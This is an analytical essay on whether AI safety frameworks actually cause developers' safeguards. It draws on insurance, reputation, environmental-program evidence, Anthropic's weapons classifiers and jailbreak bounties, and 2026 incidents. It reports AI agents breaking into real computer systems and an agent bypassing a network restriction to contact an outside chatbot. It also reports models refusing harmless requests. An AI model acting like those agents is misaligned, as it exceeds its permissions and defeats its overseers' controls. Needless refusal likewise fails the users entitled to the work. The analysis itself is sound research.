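Insurance weakens this pressure, an effect economists call moral hazard, unless the insurer monitors its customer. In the earlier worked example, a developer that would lose $1,000 million in an accident spends about $34.7 million on safety and accepts a 4.5% risk. If it buys a policy that pays $800 million of the loss, at a price that doesn't depend on its precautions, it would lose only $200 million in an accident. Its best choice is then to spend $10 million on safety and accept a 10% risk.

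An insurer can counter moral hazard by charging careless customers more, making them pay part of each loss, inspecting their safeguards or refusing to cover them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when these efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard encourages, which he calls a net regulatory effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says it didn't fund the research.

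Trout expects the effect to be strongest where other pressures fail, particularly for catastrophes that hurt people outside the market. In the worked example, if the law makes the developer responsible for all $10,000 million of society's losses but the developer has only $1,000 million, it will still spend $34.7 million. If it must insure the whole amount, and the insurer ties the premium closely to the developer's safeguards, its best choice rises to $131.4 million, which is also the best amount for society. Trout thinks insurers can add less for ordinary product faults, because liability and unhappy customers already encourage care.

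The insurance market is far from this ideal. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents falls under "silent coverage", older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. The insurer may have to pay for a loss that it never priced or asked about. The paper also reports that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, considered their customers' management of AI risk adequate. In another survey, though, only one in five businesses had mature rules for autonomous agents.

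Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI. An exclusion leaves the insured company with the full loss, which gives a solvent company more reason to be careful. But if the company cannot pay a court judgment, the victims may get nothing.

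Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI, but Trout and colleagues say it is inconsistent and at an early stage. Their proposed requirements include asking about safeguards, testing a system before covering it, having experts attack it, and repeating the tests while the policy lasts. They think cover worth billions of dollars could be available by 2030. Many of the listed contributors work for insurers and brokers that would sell it, though they don't necessarily endorse every claim.

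Even then, ordinary insurance policies would not cover the disasters that safety frameworks are supposed to address. More than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude some of these losses for now. They favour special arrangements for weapons of mass destruction, collapsed infrastructure and loss of control, possibly including government support and a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers.

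In a 2025 article, Trout proposes requiring developers to buy catastrophe cover, preferably from a single mutual insurer. He would ban them from relying on a captive, an insurer owned entirely by the company it covers. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive. A captive can set aside money for claims, but it is unlikely to demand safeguards that its owner doesn't want.

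### One accident and everyone's reputation

Investors in OpenAI worried about images generated by Grok, a competitor's model. Anthropic has warned its own investors that an accident at any developer could hurt the whole industry. Trout argues that all developers take less care when they share a reputation, because careless firms can benefit from the trust that careful ones have earned.

Suppose an accident at any one of five equally large developers would cost each of them $2 billion in lost trust, or $10 billion across the industry. Each developer would consider only its own $2 billion loss when choosing its safeguards. In the Gordon-Loeb model, it would accept about 2.2 times the risk that would be best for the industry as a whole, even without counting harm to the public.

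According to Trout, the argument applies less to everyday failures, because reviews and published tests make everyday reliability fairly visible. Customers can't compare companies' risks of a rare catastrophe this way, so after the first catastrophe they may distrust every company.

No AI accident has yet provided a direct test, so Trout turns to nuclear power. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to a backlash that hurt operators across the United States. The operators concluded that they were "hostages of each other" and created a body to inspect one another's plants. This body later shared its findings with a mutual insurer, which used them to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself, though he stresses that government regulators could still revoke licences.

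He also writes that when Three Mile Island's owner sued the manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to help hide each other's mistakes. The plant was insured, so insurance alone had not prevented the accident.

Trout adds that good intentions wouldn't solve the problem. If five well-meaning developers independently assess a dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to release, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will release it. To prevent this, developers would have to share information or check each other's decisions.

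### When waiting for a scandal fails

Fear of scandal works best for failures that happen early and often and do limited damage each time, because developers can learn from them. OpenAI, for example, was able to withdraw its flattering model within days. But a model that helps one skilled person cause a pandemic with an engineered virus might never have embarrassed its developer before, and withdrawing the model wouldn't stop the virus from spreading. Near misses can provide some warning, as when OpenAI paused training after its agents' break-ins in 2026, but a developer can't count on having one first.

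Some developers also attract customers with looser guardrails. *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (Thubron, 2026) describes Grok as famous for them. A reply that would humiliate Google might be good advertising for such a product, at least until such replies become illegal or threaten an important partnership. Reputation therefore has less influence over the developers whose models may need the most restraint.

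A developer's efforts to avoid one scandal can also cause another. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explains that Google had tuned Gemini to avoid familiar failures, such as violent or sexual pictures, and to show a range of people. The tuning didn't allow for requests where a range would be plainly wrong, which led to some of the images that embarrassed the company. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

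Age limits involve a similar trade-off. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's age-prediction software had classed some adults as teenagers. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 and the software is wrong about 10% of each group. It would give ten minors the adult version and 90 adults the restricted one. OpenAI could catch more of the minors by restricting every user whose age is uncertain, but it would also restrict many more adults. A developer that fears headlines about children will probably accept this, because the news rarely covers adults who can't get a frank answer about medication or sex.

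## Why shared motives hide a framework's effect

Customers, app stores, rivals, journalists and courts all give developers reasons to make their models safer. A sceptic can turn this into an argument that safety frameworks add nothing:

1. The safeguard serves the developer's commercial interest.
2. Without a framework, the developer would have seen this and acted at the same time and to the same degree.
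3. So the safeguard would exist without the framework.
4. So the framework deserves no credit for it.

This is plainly right for some safeguards. Microsoft, for example, capped the length of Bing's conversations before it had a framework. But the argument works only if every step holds, and the second step often doesn't.

### Whether the safeguard pays

Some safety work, including some research, is clearly profitable. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made AI systems more useful.

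That example supports the sceptic, but it also shows a problem with judging motives in hindsight. A safeguard that is profitable today may not have looked profitable when the developer decided to build it. If the developer expected to lose money on it, profit can't have been the reason for building it.

A safeguard may also be worth its cost only in a mild form. A filter that refuses obvious requests for a nerve-agent recipe costs little and prevents bad publicity, but a stricter one that also refuses chemistry students' questions will lose some customers. The sceptic therefore has to show that the version the developer actually built was worth its cost.

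### Whether the developer would have acted anyway

Companies often fail to do what would profit them. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, in *Does Management Matter?*, gave free management advice to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms and compared them with other plants. Adopting the recommended practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year. The firms hadn't adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information, and competition hadn't driven the badly managed firms out of business.

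Telling firms that a practice saves money isn't always enough to get them to adopt it. A project at the chemical company Dow cut toxic emissions by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year, according to the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, then invited 65 other firms to try something similar, and none accepted.

The sceptic can reply that the 65 firms may have had good reasons to decline, because managers see costs that outsiders overlook. *Attributing Benefits to Voluntary Programs* (Boyd and Manson, 2011) cites a study of ways to reduce pollution at a large oil refinery. Most of the options would have lost money, and only one would have earned more than the refinery's usual projects.

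AI developers employ many analysts, but the dangers they look for can be hard to detect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to prevent this, but it later wrote that its checks before release had given no warning that the models were so severely misaligned, or willing to act against their developer's intentions. Commercial motives can't lead a developer to fix a problem it doesn't know about. A framework that requires tests makes the developer more likely to find such problems, though the existing tests missed this one.

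Managers may put off fixing even the problems they know about. From early April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*. Business customers had wanted all three for years, so some of this work would probably have been profitable earlier. But at around the same time, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because of the model's hacking abilities, which may have made the work much more urgent. The second step of the sceptic's argument therefore requires evidence of what a particular company would have done and when, not just evidence that a safeguard is profitable.

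### What the credit is for

If the first two steps hold, the third follows. But people who make the argument often show only that the developer would eventually have built some version of the safeguard, and then deny the framework any credit. The framework could still change how strict the safeguard is, when it starts, which models and harms it covers, and how long it lasts.

Boyd and Manson faced the same problem when they studied voluntary programmes run by the American Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in which companies agree to cut waste or pollution by more than the law requires. They credit a programme with any change that would not have happened without it, or would have happened less widely or more slowly. More than half of the companies interviewed about one programme had already been considering the steps they later took under it. For some, joining still sped up the work.

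The cable maker Okonite, one of the participants, wanted to save money, compete better and look after the environment. It could have done all of this alone, but joining helped it decide to invest in upgrades, and it removed lead from its processes sooner. Boyd and Manson say that other motives don't prove a programme had no effect, but do make the effect much harder to isolate.

A framework can reduce risk substantially by getting a developer to adopt a safeguard sooner. Suppose a filter lowers the chance of a serious incident from 6% a year to 2%. A framework that brings the filter forward by nine months lowers the chance of an incident by about three percentage points, even if the developer would eventually have built the same filter anyway.

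### Four causal patterns

An observer who sees a framework and a safeguard at the same company can't tell how the two are connected. There are at least four possibilities. One is a common cause, such as banks that ask a developer for both a written safety policy and a filter against fraud:

framework ← customer demand → safeguard

If the developer withdrew the policy, the filter would stay. The sceptic is right about this case.

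A commercial motive can also work through the framework:

customer demand → framework → safeguard

Suppose the same developer writes its safety framework to reassure the banks and, to make it sound serious, promises to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. The banks didn't ask for these tests, and the staff wouldn't run them if the framework didn't require it. A sceptic who traces the tests back to a commercial motive is right about the motive but wrong to conclude that the framework had no effect.

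Overdetermination is harder to judge, because each cause would have been enough without the other:

commercial motive → safeguard ← framework

OpenAI's security measures of August 2026 may be an example. OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for work involving its Astra model because it had determined that Astra might have a "critical" level of cyber capability, a term from its framework. But *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) links the new security rules to the attack on Hugging Face. If either reason would have been enough on its own, removing the framework would have changed nothing, and neither would removing the embarrassment and cost of the attack. The sceptic therefore can't use this test to credit commercial motives instead of the framework.

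A redundant framework can still be worth having as a backup. Suppose commercial pressure has a 90% chance of producing a safeguard, and a framework has a 70% chance of producing it independently. Together they produce it 97% of the time. Commercial pressure alone would have been enough in most cases where the framework works, but nobody knows in advance which cases those are.

In the last pattern, the cause changes over time:

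at launch: commercial motive → safeguard
later: framework → safeguard

Suppose a developer launches a powerful new model with a filter that blocks help with hacking, which it added because customers and journalists were watching closely. A year later, the journalists have moved on and customers complain that the filter blocks legitimate security work, but the developer keeps it because its framework requires it. Outsiders see no change, because the filter has been there since launch. In Boyd and Manson's interviews, some companies similarly kept projects going through hard economic times because they had committed to them.

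### A gap of 36 points with no effect

If the same factor leads developers to adopt both a framework and a safeguard, a useless framework can look very effective. In an invented example, 90% of business-focused developers and 30% of consumer-focused ones have a certain safeguard, whether or not they have a framework. Of 100 developers that adopted a framework, 80 are business-focused, compared with 20 of 100 that didn't. The safeguard is therefore present at 78 of the adopters and 42 of the non-adopters, even though the framework has no effect.

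| | With a framework | Without a framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business-focused developers | 72 of 80 have the safeguard | 18 of 20 |
| Consumer-focused developers | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| All developers | 78 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

The safeguard is 36 percentage points more common among developers that adopt a framework, but only because they have more business customers. Adopting a framework has no effect on any of these developers.

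A researcher who knows which developers are business-focused can compare developers with the same focus, and the gap disappears. But real companies sell to both businesses and other customers and don't publish every contract, so the researcher has to guess. If the researcher misclassifies one in five developers in each group, a gap of about 26 points remains among developers classified the same way. Adjusting for the guessed focus therefore removes only about a quarter of the error.

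The gap can also include a small real effect. Suppose a framework does nothing for business-focused developers but raises the share of consumer-focused ones with the safeguard from 30% to 50%. Then 82 of the 100 adopters have the safeguard, and the gap is 40 points, only four of which are due to the framework. All four come from the developers with the weakest commercial motive, where a framework can change the most.

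### Comparing companies and comparing years

Researchers know this problem well from environmental policy. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih point out in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* that companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, and that this choice may be related to how much they would have cut pollution anyway. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* argues that self-selection and poor data have led people to overstate what such programmes achieve.

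In 1991 the EPA asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. Releases fell by 47% during the programme, and the EPA announced that the final target had been met a year early. But it measured reductions from 1988, three years before the programme began, so some of the reductions it counted may have come before any company joined.

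*Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) examined 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had joined the program. Only some of the facilities had also made their own commitment. After controlling for other influences, the study found no link between a facility's commitment and the fall in its emissions. A study by Bi and Khanna with a different comparison group did find a decline. Because every parent company in the 2011 study had joined, the comparison would have missed a company-wide effort, which would have reached both groups of facilities.

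The evidence on AI is much thinner. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises that most of them made in 2023. The seven that signed in July averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. The researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the promises better, which would be a common cause of both the early signing and the higher scores.

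They also scored only what companies had published. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, although weights are among their most valuable property. Some were probably doing more than they disclosed, since describing security measures can help attackers. A company that publishes a framework may also publish more about its safeguards, and would then score higher even if its practices were the same as everyone else's.

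Comparing one developer before and after it adopts a framework avoids some of the problems caused by differences between companies. But between 2023 and 2026, models became more capable, and developers gained many more customers and faced new lawsuits. Any of these changes could explain new safeguards. Comparing developers with each other can instead understate a framework's effect, because they copy one another. If one developer's framework leads it to invent a better filter and its rivals adopt the filter too, the gap between them shrinks and the framework looks less useful than it was.

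The new laws add another confounder, and California's can also affect a company's practices through a framework. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with that law. A new safeguard at Anthropic might now be due to its voluntary policy, the compliance document, the law itself, or none of them.

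### How embarrassment makes a framework work

Karnofsky, who helped devise these policies, expected them to work through the threat of embarrassment rather than by binding companies absolutely. He thought a company would work hard to avoid falling short of a standard it had publicly linked to safe development. He calls such a goal a forcing function, because it makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone.

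If he is right, frameworks work through reputation, which is also the main alternative explanation for the practices they appear to produce. A developer without a framework already worries about whatever journalists and users happen to notice, and adopting one means it can also be embarrassed about something they would never have looked for. Almost anyone can understand that a company broke its promise, even if few can judge whether its filter against help with pathogens is good enough.

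Much of the pressure comes from inside the company. A safeguard can require work from many teams, each with its own manager and priorities, and it fails if one team doesn't do its part. Karnofsky writes that everyone at Anthropic knew leadership had publicly declared certain goals, so people who endangered them met resistance and could expect the dispute to go to someone more senior. After the company published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, staff considering a change often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. That may prevent small weakenings of the safeguards that no customer would have noticed.

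A careful researcher might try to remove the influence of reputation by comparing developers that would be equally embarrassed by a safety lapse. This would also remove some of the framework's effect, because the framework itself creates part of that embarrassment.

A developer risks embarrassment only if people pay attention. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post about the promises made in May 2024, complained that people mostly looked at whether a company had a plan, and hardly at what the plan contained or whether the company followed it. A developer can satisfy them by publishing almost any plan.

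xAI's framework of August 2025, for example, ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company's explanation was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

A developer can also avoid embarrassment by concluding that its model isn't dangerous enough to trigger the promise. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure of this kind as Anthropic approached its next thresholds, where the old policy would have required it to slow down. He doesn't think the pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions, but it was partly why he wanted the policy changed. He thinks a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner will probably finish a race faster by chasing a personal best than a world record.

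He also thinks frameworks depend on employees who take them seriously, and he would expect a framework to have little or no effect at a company without such people. Those employees are also a confounder, since they would argue for safeguards even without a framework. An effect found at Anthropic, which has many of them, might therefore not carry over to a company with few.

### What insiders can know

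Employees see things that outsiders can't, such as who asked for a safeguard, who objected, and which argument got it funded, but they don't all see the same things. Karnofsky began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy and joined full-time in January 2025. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical response to the changes he promoted, points out that he wasn't at the company when it made its original commitments. He is therefore a good witness to how the policy affected later work but a weaker one to what Anthropic had been planning before the policy existed, and estimating the policy's counterfactual effect requires evidence of both.

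Insiders also have reasons to make their company look good, since they may own shares in it and their reputations depend partly on its success. Vidovic and Khanna cite research showing a similar problem in environmental reporting, where American companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts were strategically biased. Former employees can be biased too, if they left after losing an argument.

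Someone who saw a company adopt a safeguard may be sincere but wrong about the cause. An engineer who wants a filter because a customer asked for it might cite the framework in a meeting, since colleagues will find that argument harder to refuse. The minutes would list the framework as the reason. A colleague who wants the filter because of worries about pandemics might talk about sales instead. Records of what people said show which arguments worked in that company, but they may not show why anyone raised the subject.

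Testimony deserves more weight if it is specific, it includes things the company would rather not admit, and documents from the time support it. The most valuable document would be a plan or budget from before the framework, showing what the developer already intended to do. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did about each commitment, partly to show whether they made changes they wouldn't have made otherwise.

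Outside reviewers could check these accounts. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, have committed to commissioning reviews of whether they follow their frameworks. Reviewers with access to internal records could also ask about earlier plans, although they wouldn't need to if they were only checking compliance.

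### Four tests for a safeguard

Nobody can observe how the same developer would act without its framework, so the best available evidence of the framework's effect comes from safeguards that other motives don't explain well. Four questions help identify these safeguards.

If a developer accepts a safeguard that clearly costs more than it earns, profit is a poor explanation for it. The cost includes delays, engineers' time and lost customers as well as the direct expense. But outsiders often can't see the gains, especially the accidents that didn't happen. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, after break-ins by its models, Anthropic paused some training to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments it uses for tests. The pauses were costly, but another break-in might have cost more.

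Boyd and Manson think a voluntary programme that certifies or rewards good environmental performance has the best claim to credit when buyers can't easily observe that performance and no other certificate covers it. By the same reasoning, a safety framework has a good claim to credit for a safeguard whose absence customers wouldn't notice, such as a filter against expert misuse, if cloud platforms, insurers and journalists don't check it either.

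When a safety practice matches a framework, a match with the framework's trigger is better evidence of its effect than a match with its wording, because a company can easily apply its framework's labels to work it had already planned. If a test result crosses a threshold and the promised safeguard follows before any publicity, the framework is a strong candidate for the cause. OpenAI's security rules for Astra match the wording closely, but the attack on Hugging Face makes their timing weak evidence. Developers also have some freedom over when a trigger applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk.

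One test of a framework is whether its safeguards survive when they become expensive. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), competition weakens voluntary promises because when one developer lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classified the model as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework, this classification required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. The same month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't meet its own standards.

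A safeguard that is dropped under pressure may still have prevented harm while it was in place, and a safeguard may survive because of a new law.

The trigger also helps distinguish a framework's effect from that of founders' sincere fear of a catastrophe. Founders with that fear might pay for a safeguard that loses money and that no customer would notice, and refuse to give it up when it becomes expensive. They would pass three of the tests without any framework, but they would have no particular reason to wait for a model to cross a published threshold, or to do exactly what the framework promised when it did.

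## Safeguards that cost developers money or customers

Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons turn away some paying scientists, use extra computing power and prevent a harm that few customers would notice. Profit explains these classifiers less well than it explains almost any other safeguard. In 2026 developers also withheld powerful models from most customers, paused training and shelved a planned release. Such costs are evidence against a profit motive, but a developer might accept them for reasons other than profit or a safety framework.

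### How the weapons classifiers work

The knowledge behind a biological weapon can look like ordinary laboratory work, so a filter has to learn where the line is. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic teaches it:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of topics to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and topics to allow, such as school chemistry.
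2. A language model without safety training writes example questions and answers for both lists. Software translates and rewords them, and disguises some of them as an attacker might.
3. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the examples. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, and can cut it off partway.

The safeguards are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that bypass them on most questions in a field. Someone with little training would need many reliable, detailed answers to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works once or twice is much less useful to them.

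To test a prototype of its classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people made serious attempts, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their reports contained all ten answers in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it would have been very hard to sell. The researchers then added many more examples of harmless content and built the classifiers from a smaller model.

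A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a cheaper system that judges each answer together with the request. A simple check screens every exchange by reusing calculations the model has already made. Only the roughly 5.5% that look suspicious go to a more expensive classifier.

| Version | Ordinary traffic refused | Extra computing | Test result |
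| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype | About 44% | More than the improved version | No universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours or more |
| Improved version, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 23.7% | Blocked over 95% of automated attacks, against 14% without it |
| 2026 version | 0.05% | 3.5% of the previous generation's extra computing | One serious weakness in about 1,700 hours, no universal jailbreak |

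Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Out of a million ordinary requests, the prototype would have refused 440,000, the improved version 3,800 more than usual, and the 2026 version 500. Computing costs also fell sharply. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the improved version would add about $237 million if it covered all traffic. The 2026 version would add roughly $8 million, assuming that the previous generation cost about as much as the version in the 2025 paper.

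Sharma and colleagues described the costs of the improved classifiers as limited. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that almost the same costs had made the system less practical to deploy. The classifiers are therefore better evidence about Anthropic's motives in 2025, when they were expensive, than in 2026, when keeping them cost little. Commercial pressure probably explains much of the fall in cost, though not necessarily the decision to build the classifiers.

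### Why Anthropic switched them on in May 2025

Anthropic first deployed the classifiers with its Claude Opus 4 model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but couldn't rule it out because Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to weapons. Anthropic said its policy requires the stricter safeguards unless the company has determined that a model is far enough below the threshold.

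The timing of the classifiers fits the framework well. Anthropic ran the predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, without them because it judged that model to be far enough below the threshold. It also judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model tested alongside Opus 4, did not approach the threshold, and it announced the classifiers only for Opus 4. A company mainly protecting its brand would have had less reason to limit them to Opus 4, since a headline about Claude and bioweapons would hurt it whichever model was involved.

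What the classifiers block also suggests a motive other than avoiding embarrassment. At first they covered only biological weapons and targeted long, detailed help with making one. Anthropic did not design them to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin, though a journalist looking for an embarrassing screenshot would probably ask for that kind of fact.

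The best rival explanation is that Anthropic's leaders were afraid of bioweapons. They would then have wanted such a filter even without a policy, and would also have put it on the most capable model first. Anthropic may also have wanted to advertise, since announcing that a model may need special protection shows customers how capable it is. But a much weaker filter would have worked as advertising, without the bounties or the refused requests. Anthropic also lowered the commercial cost by letting vetted organisations apply for exemptions, but a company might do that whatever its reason for building the filter.

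In a footnote to their January 2025 paper, written before the activation, Sharma and colleagues describe the work as part of Anthropic's commitments under its policy. This evidence is more credible than a later recollection because they wrote it a year before the company had to defend the policy's record. However, researchers may describe work they already wanted to do in terms their employer favours.

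### The departments that had to cooperate

Anthropic's own verdict in 2026 was that the policy had prompted the classifiers and that Anthropic had been able to introduce the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs". Karnofsky makes a stronger claim. He believes the company would not have reached this level of resistance to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy. He says researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because the policy created pressure to do so, but much of his explanation is about getting the rest of the company to cooperate:

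- Engineers had to build the classifiers into live systems, keep them fast and cheap, and update them whenever those systems changed.
- When the classifiers blocked legitimate work, someone had to deal with the customers' complaints.
- Someone also had to decide which customers deserved an exemption.
- Other companies sell access to Claude on their own platforms, and they had to run the same classifiers.

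The people involved were busy and disagreed about what was dangerous. A senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that could weaken the filters, and met regularly with staff from many departments. Karnofsky expects that without the policy, only some people would have prioritized the work, and protection would have been weak.

This helps to answer the rival explanation. Leaders who fear bioweapons may want a filter, but their fear doesn't settle an argument between two departments about a customer's exemption. An internal order from the chief executive might have worked equally well, and the phrase "something very much like" the policy allows for that. But unlike the policy, a company can drop an internal order without anyone outside noticing.

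Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He doesn't rank novices making chemical or biological weapons among the worst dangers from AI, and he wonders whether moderate protection on many subjects would be better than strong protection on a few. Nine months after the activation, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If even someone who promoted the policy is unsure whether the filter improved safety enough to justify the effort, it is hard to believe that the company built it for profit.

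### What rivals' classifiers show

Anthropic reports that some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's version also works in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology, and if it is, a slower one examines it more closely.

If these companies copied Anthropic, its framework may have had an effect well beyond its own products. But OpenAI and xAI also have thresholds or limits for biology in their own frameworks, so they could have built the filters independently. The companies may also have been responding to the same events. Models from several developers became better at biology at around the same time, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, brought experts together to discuss the danger. A developer with an equally capable model and an equally strong filter but no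 framework would be good evidence that frameworks weren't needed. OpenAI and xAI can't provide that evidence because both have frameworks.

A safeguard also drives away fewer customers once competitors copy it. A biologist whose harmless question Claude refuses can switch to a competitor, but has less reason to if the competitor refuses it too. A filter that initially lost its developer business can become normal practice across the industry, and someone who looks at it a few years later may not see that adopting it was a sacrifice.

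Anthropic published its methods, except for details that might help attackers. A company that wanted only a competitive advantage would have had good reason to keep the cheaper 2026 design to itself. Publishing has some private benefits, such as attracting researchers, but it also fits the policy's stated aim of getting other companies to adopt similar safeguards.

### Models withheld and training paused in 2026

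The costly decisions of 2026 mostly concern hacking and AI agents that exceed their permissions. Their links to the frameworks vary a great deal.

| Decision | Main cost | Link to the framework | Best rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos Preview from the public | Sales of a very capable model | Weak: no threshold for hacking | Leaders' fear of attacks, liability |
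| OpenAI limits access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities | Sales to legitimate security researchers | Strong: OpenAI rated the model "Critical" | Liability, publicity after the Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI pauses training in August and September | Later products | Fairly strong in August, less clear in September | Preventing more break-ins |
| Anthropic pauses some training | Later products | Weak: it had dropped its commitment to pause | Preventing more break-ins |
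| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned release | Unclear | Customers want agents that stay within their permissions |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, although no threshold in the company's safety framework required it to. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had removed references to cyber operations from the framework that February. Earlier versions had listed them only as something Anthropic was assessing. The framework may still have helped indirectly, by getting staff used to testing models and discussing the results before a release.

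Withholding a model could cost a company fewer sales if it lacks the computing capacity to serve every customer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. But a shortage alone would be a reason to raise prices or ration use, and it wouldn't explain why Anthropic cited hacking.

There was demand for Mythos. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes an October court filing suggesting that the Pentagon was still interested in the model months after excluding Anthropic's products. Morningstar's analyst advised investors to watch whether safeguards might limit how Anthropic makes money from its most capable models. The most plausible reasons for Anthropic to accept such a limit are liability and its leaders' own fears, which outsiders can't easily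 tell apart.

The framework is a more plausible explanation for the restrictions on Astra. OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, and on 1 September it gave the model that rating. It began releasing Astra two days later, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. The rating and the restriction are both consistent with the framework. But they also came after the breach of Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI had good reason to fear lawsuits and bad press if a customer used Astra for an attack.

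OpenAI has said it plans to widen access and loosen some of the restrictions. If it does so after better safeguards pass demanding tests, that would suggest the framework still guides the decision, but commerce would be the better explanation if OpenAI is responding to security companies buying from a competitor.

The August pause similarly had two causes. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Its framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level, so the delay roughly fits the framework. But OpenAI would also have wanted to find out how its agents had broken into another company before it trained more of them.

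The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports a further pause, after an agent got around a network restriction during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models and resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Such a broad response is harder to explain by the direct cost of the incident, which did little visible harm. But the incident came two months after the Hugging Face breach, when even a minor escape could make news.

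A pause can also cost less than it seems to, because the developer can still use its chips to serve customers or run safer kinds of training. The main loss is time, which matters most when competitors keep going.

Anthropic's pauses have a weaker link to its framework. In August 2026 it said it had halted some outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Six months earlier it had dropped its commitment to pause, so that commitment can't be the reason. Its models had broken into real organisations' systems, and it needed to prevent a repeat for its customers' sake as well as the public's.

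Government pressure is a poor explanation for the August pauses. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI developers, according to Axios, but a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face breach opened only in September. That month President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Officials may have influenced later decisions more, because both companies then faced an active investigation.

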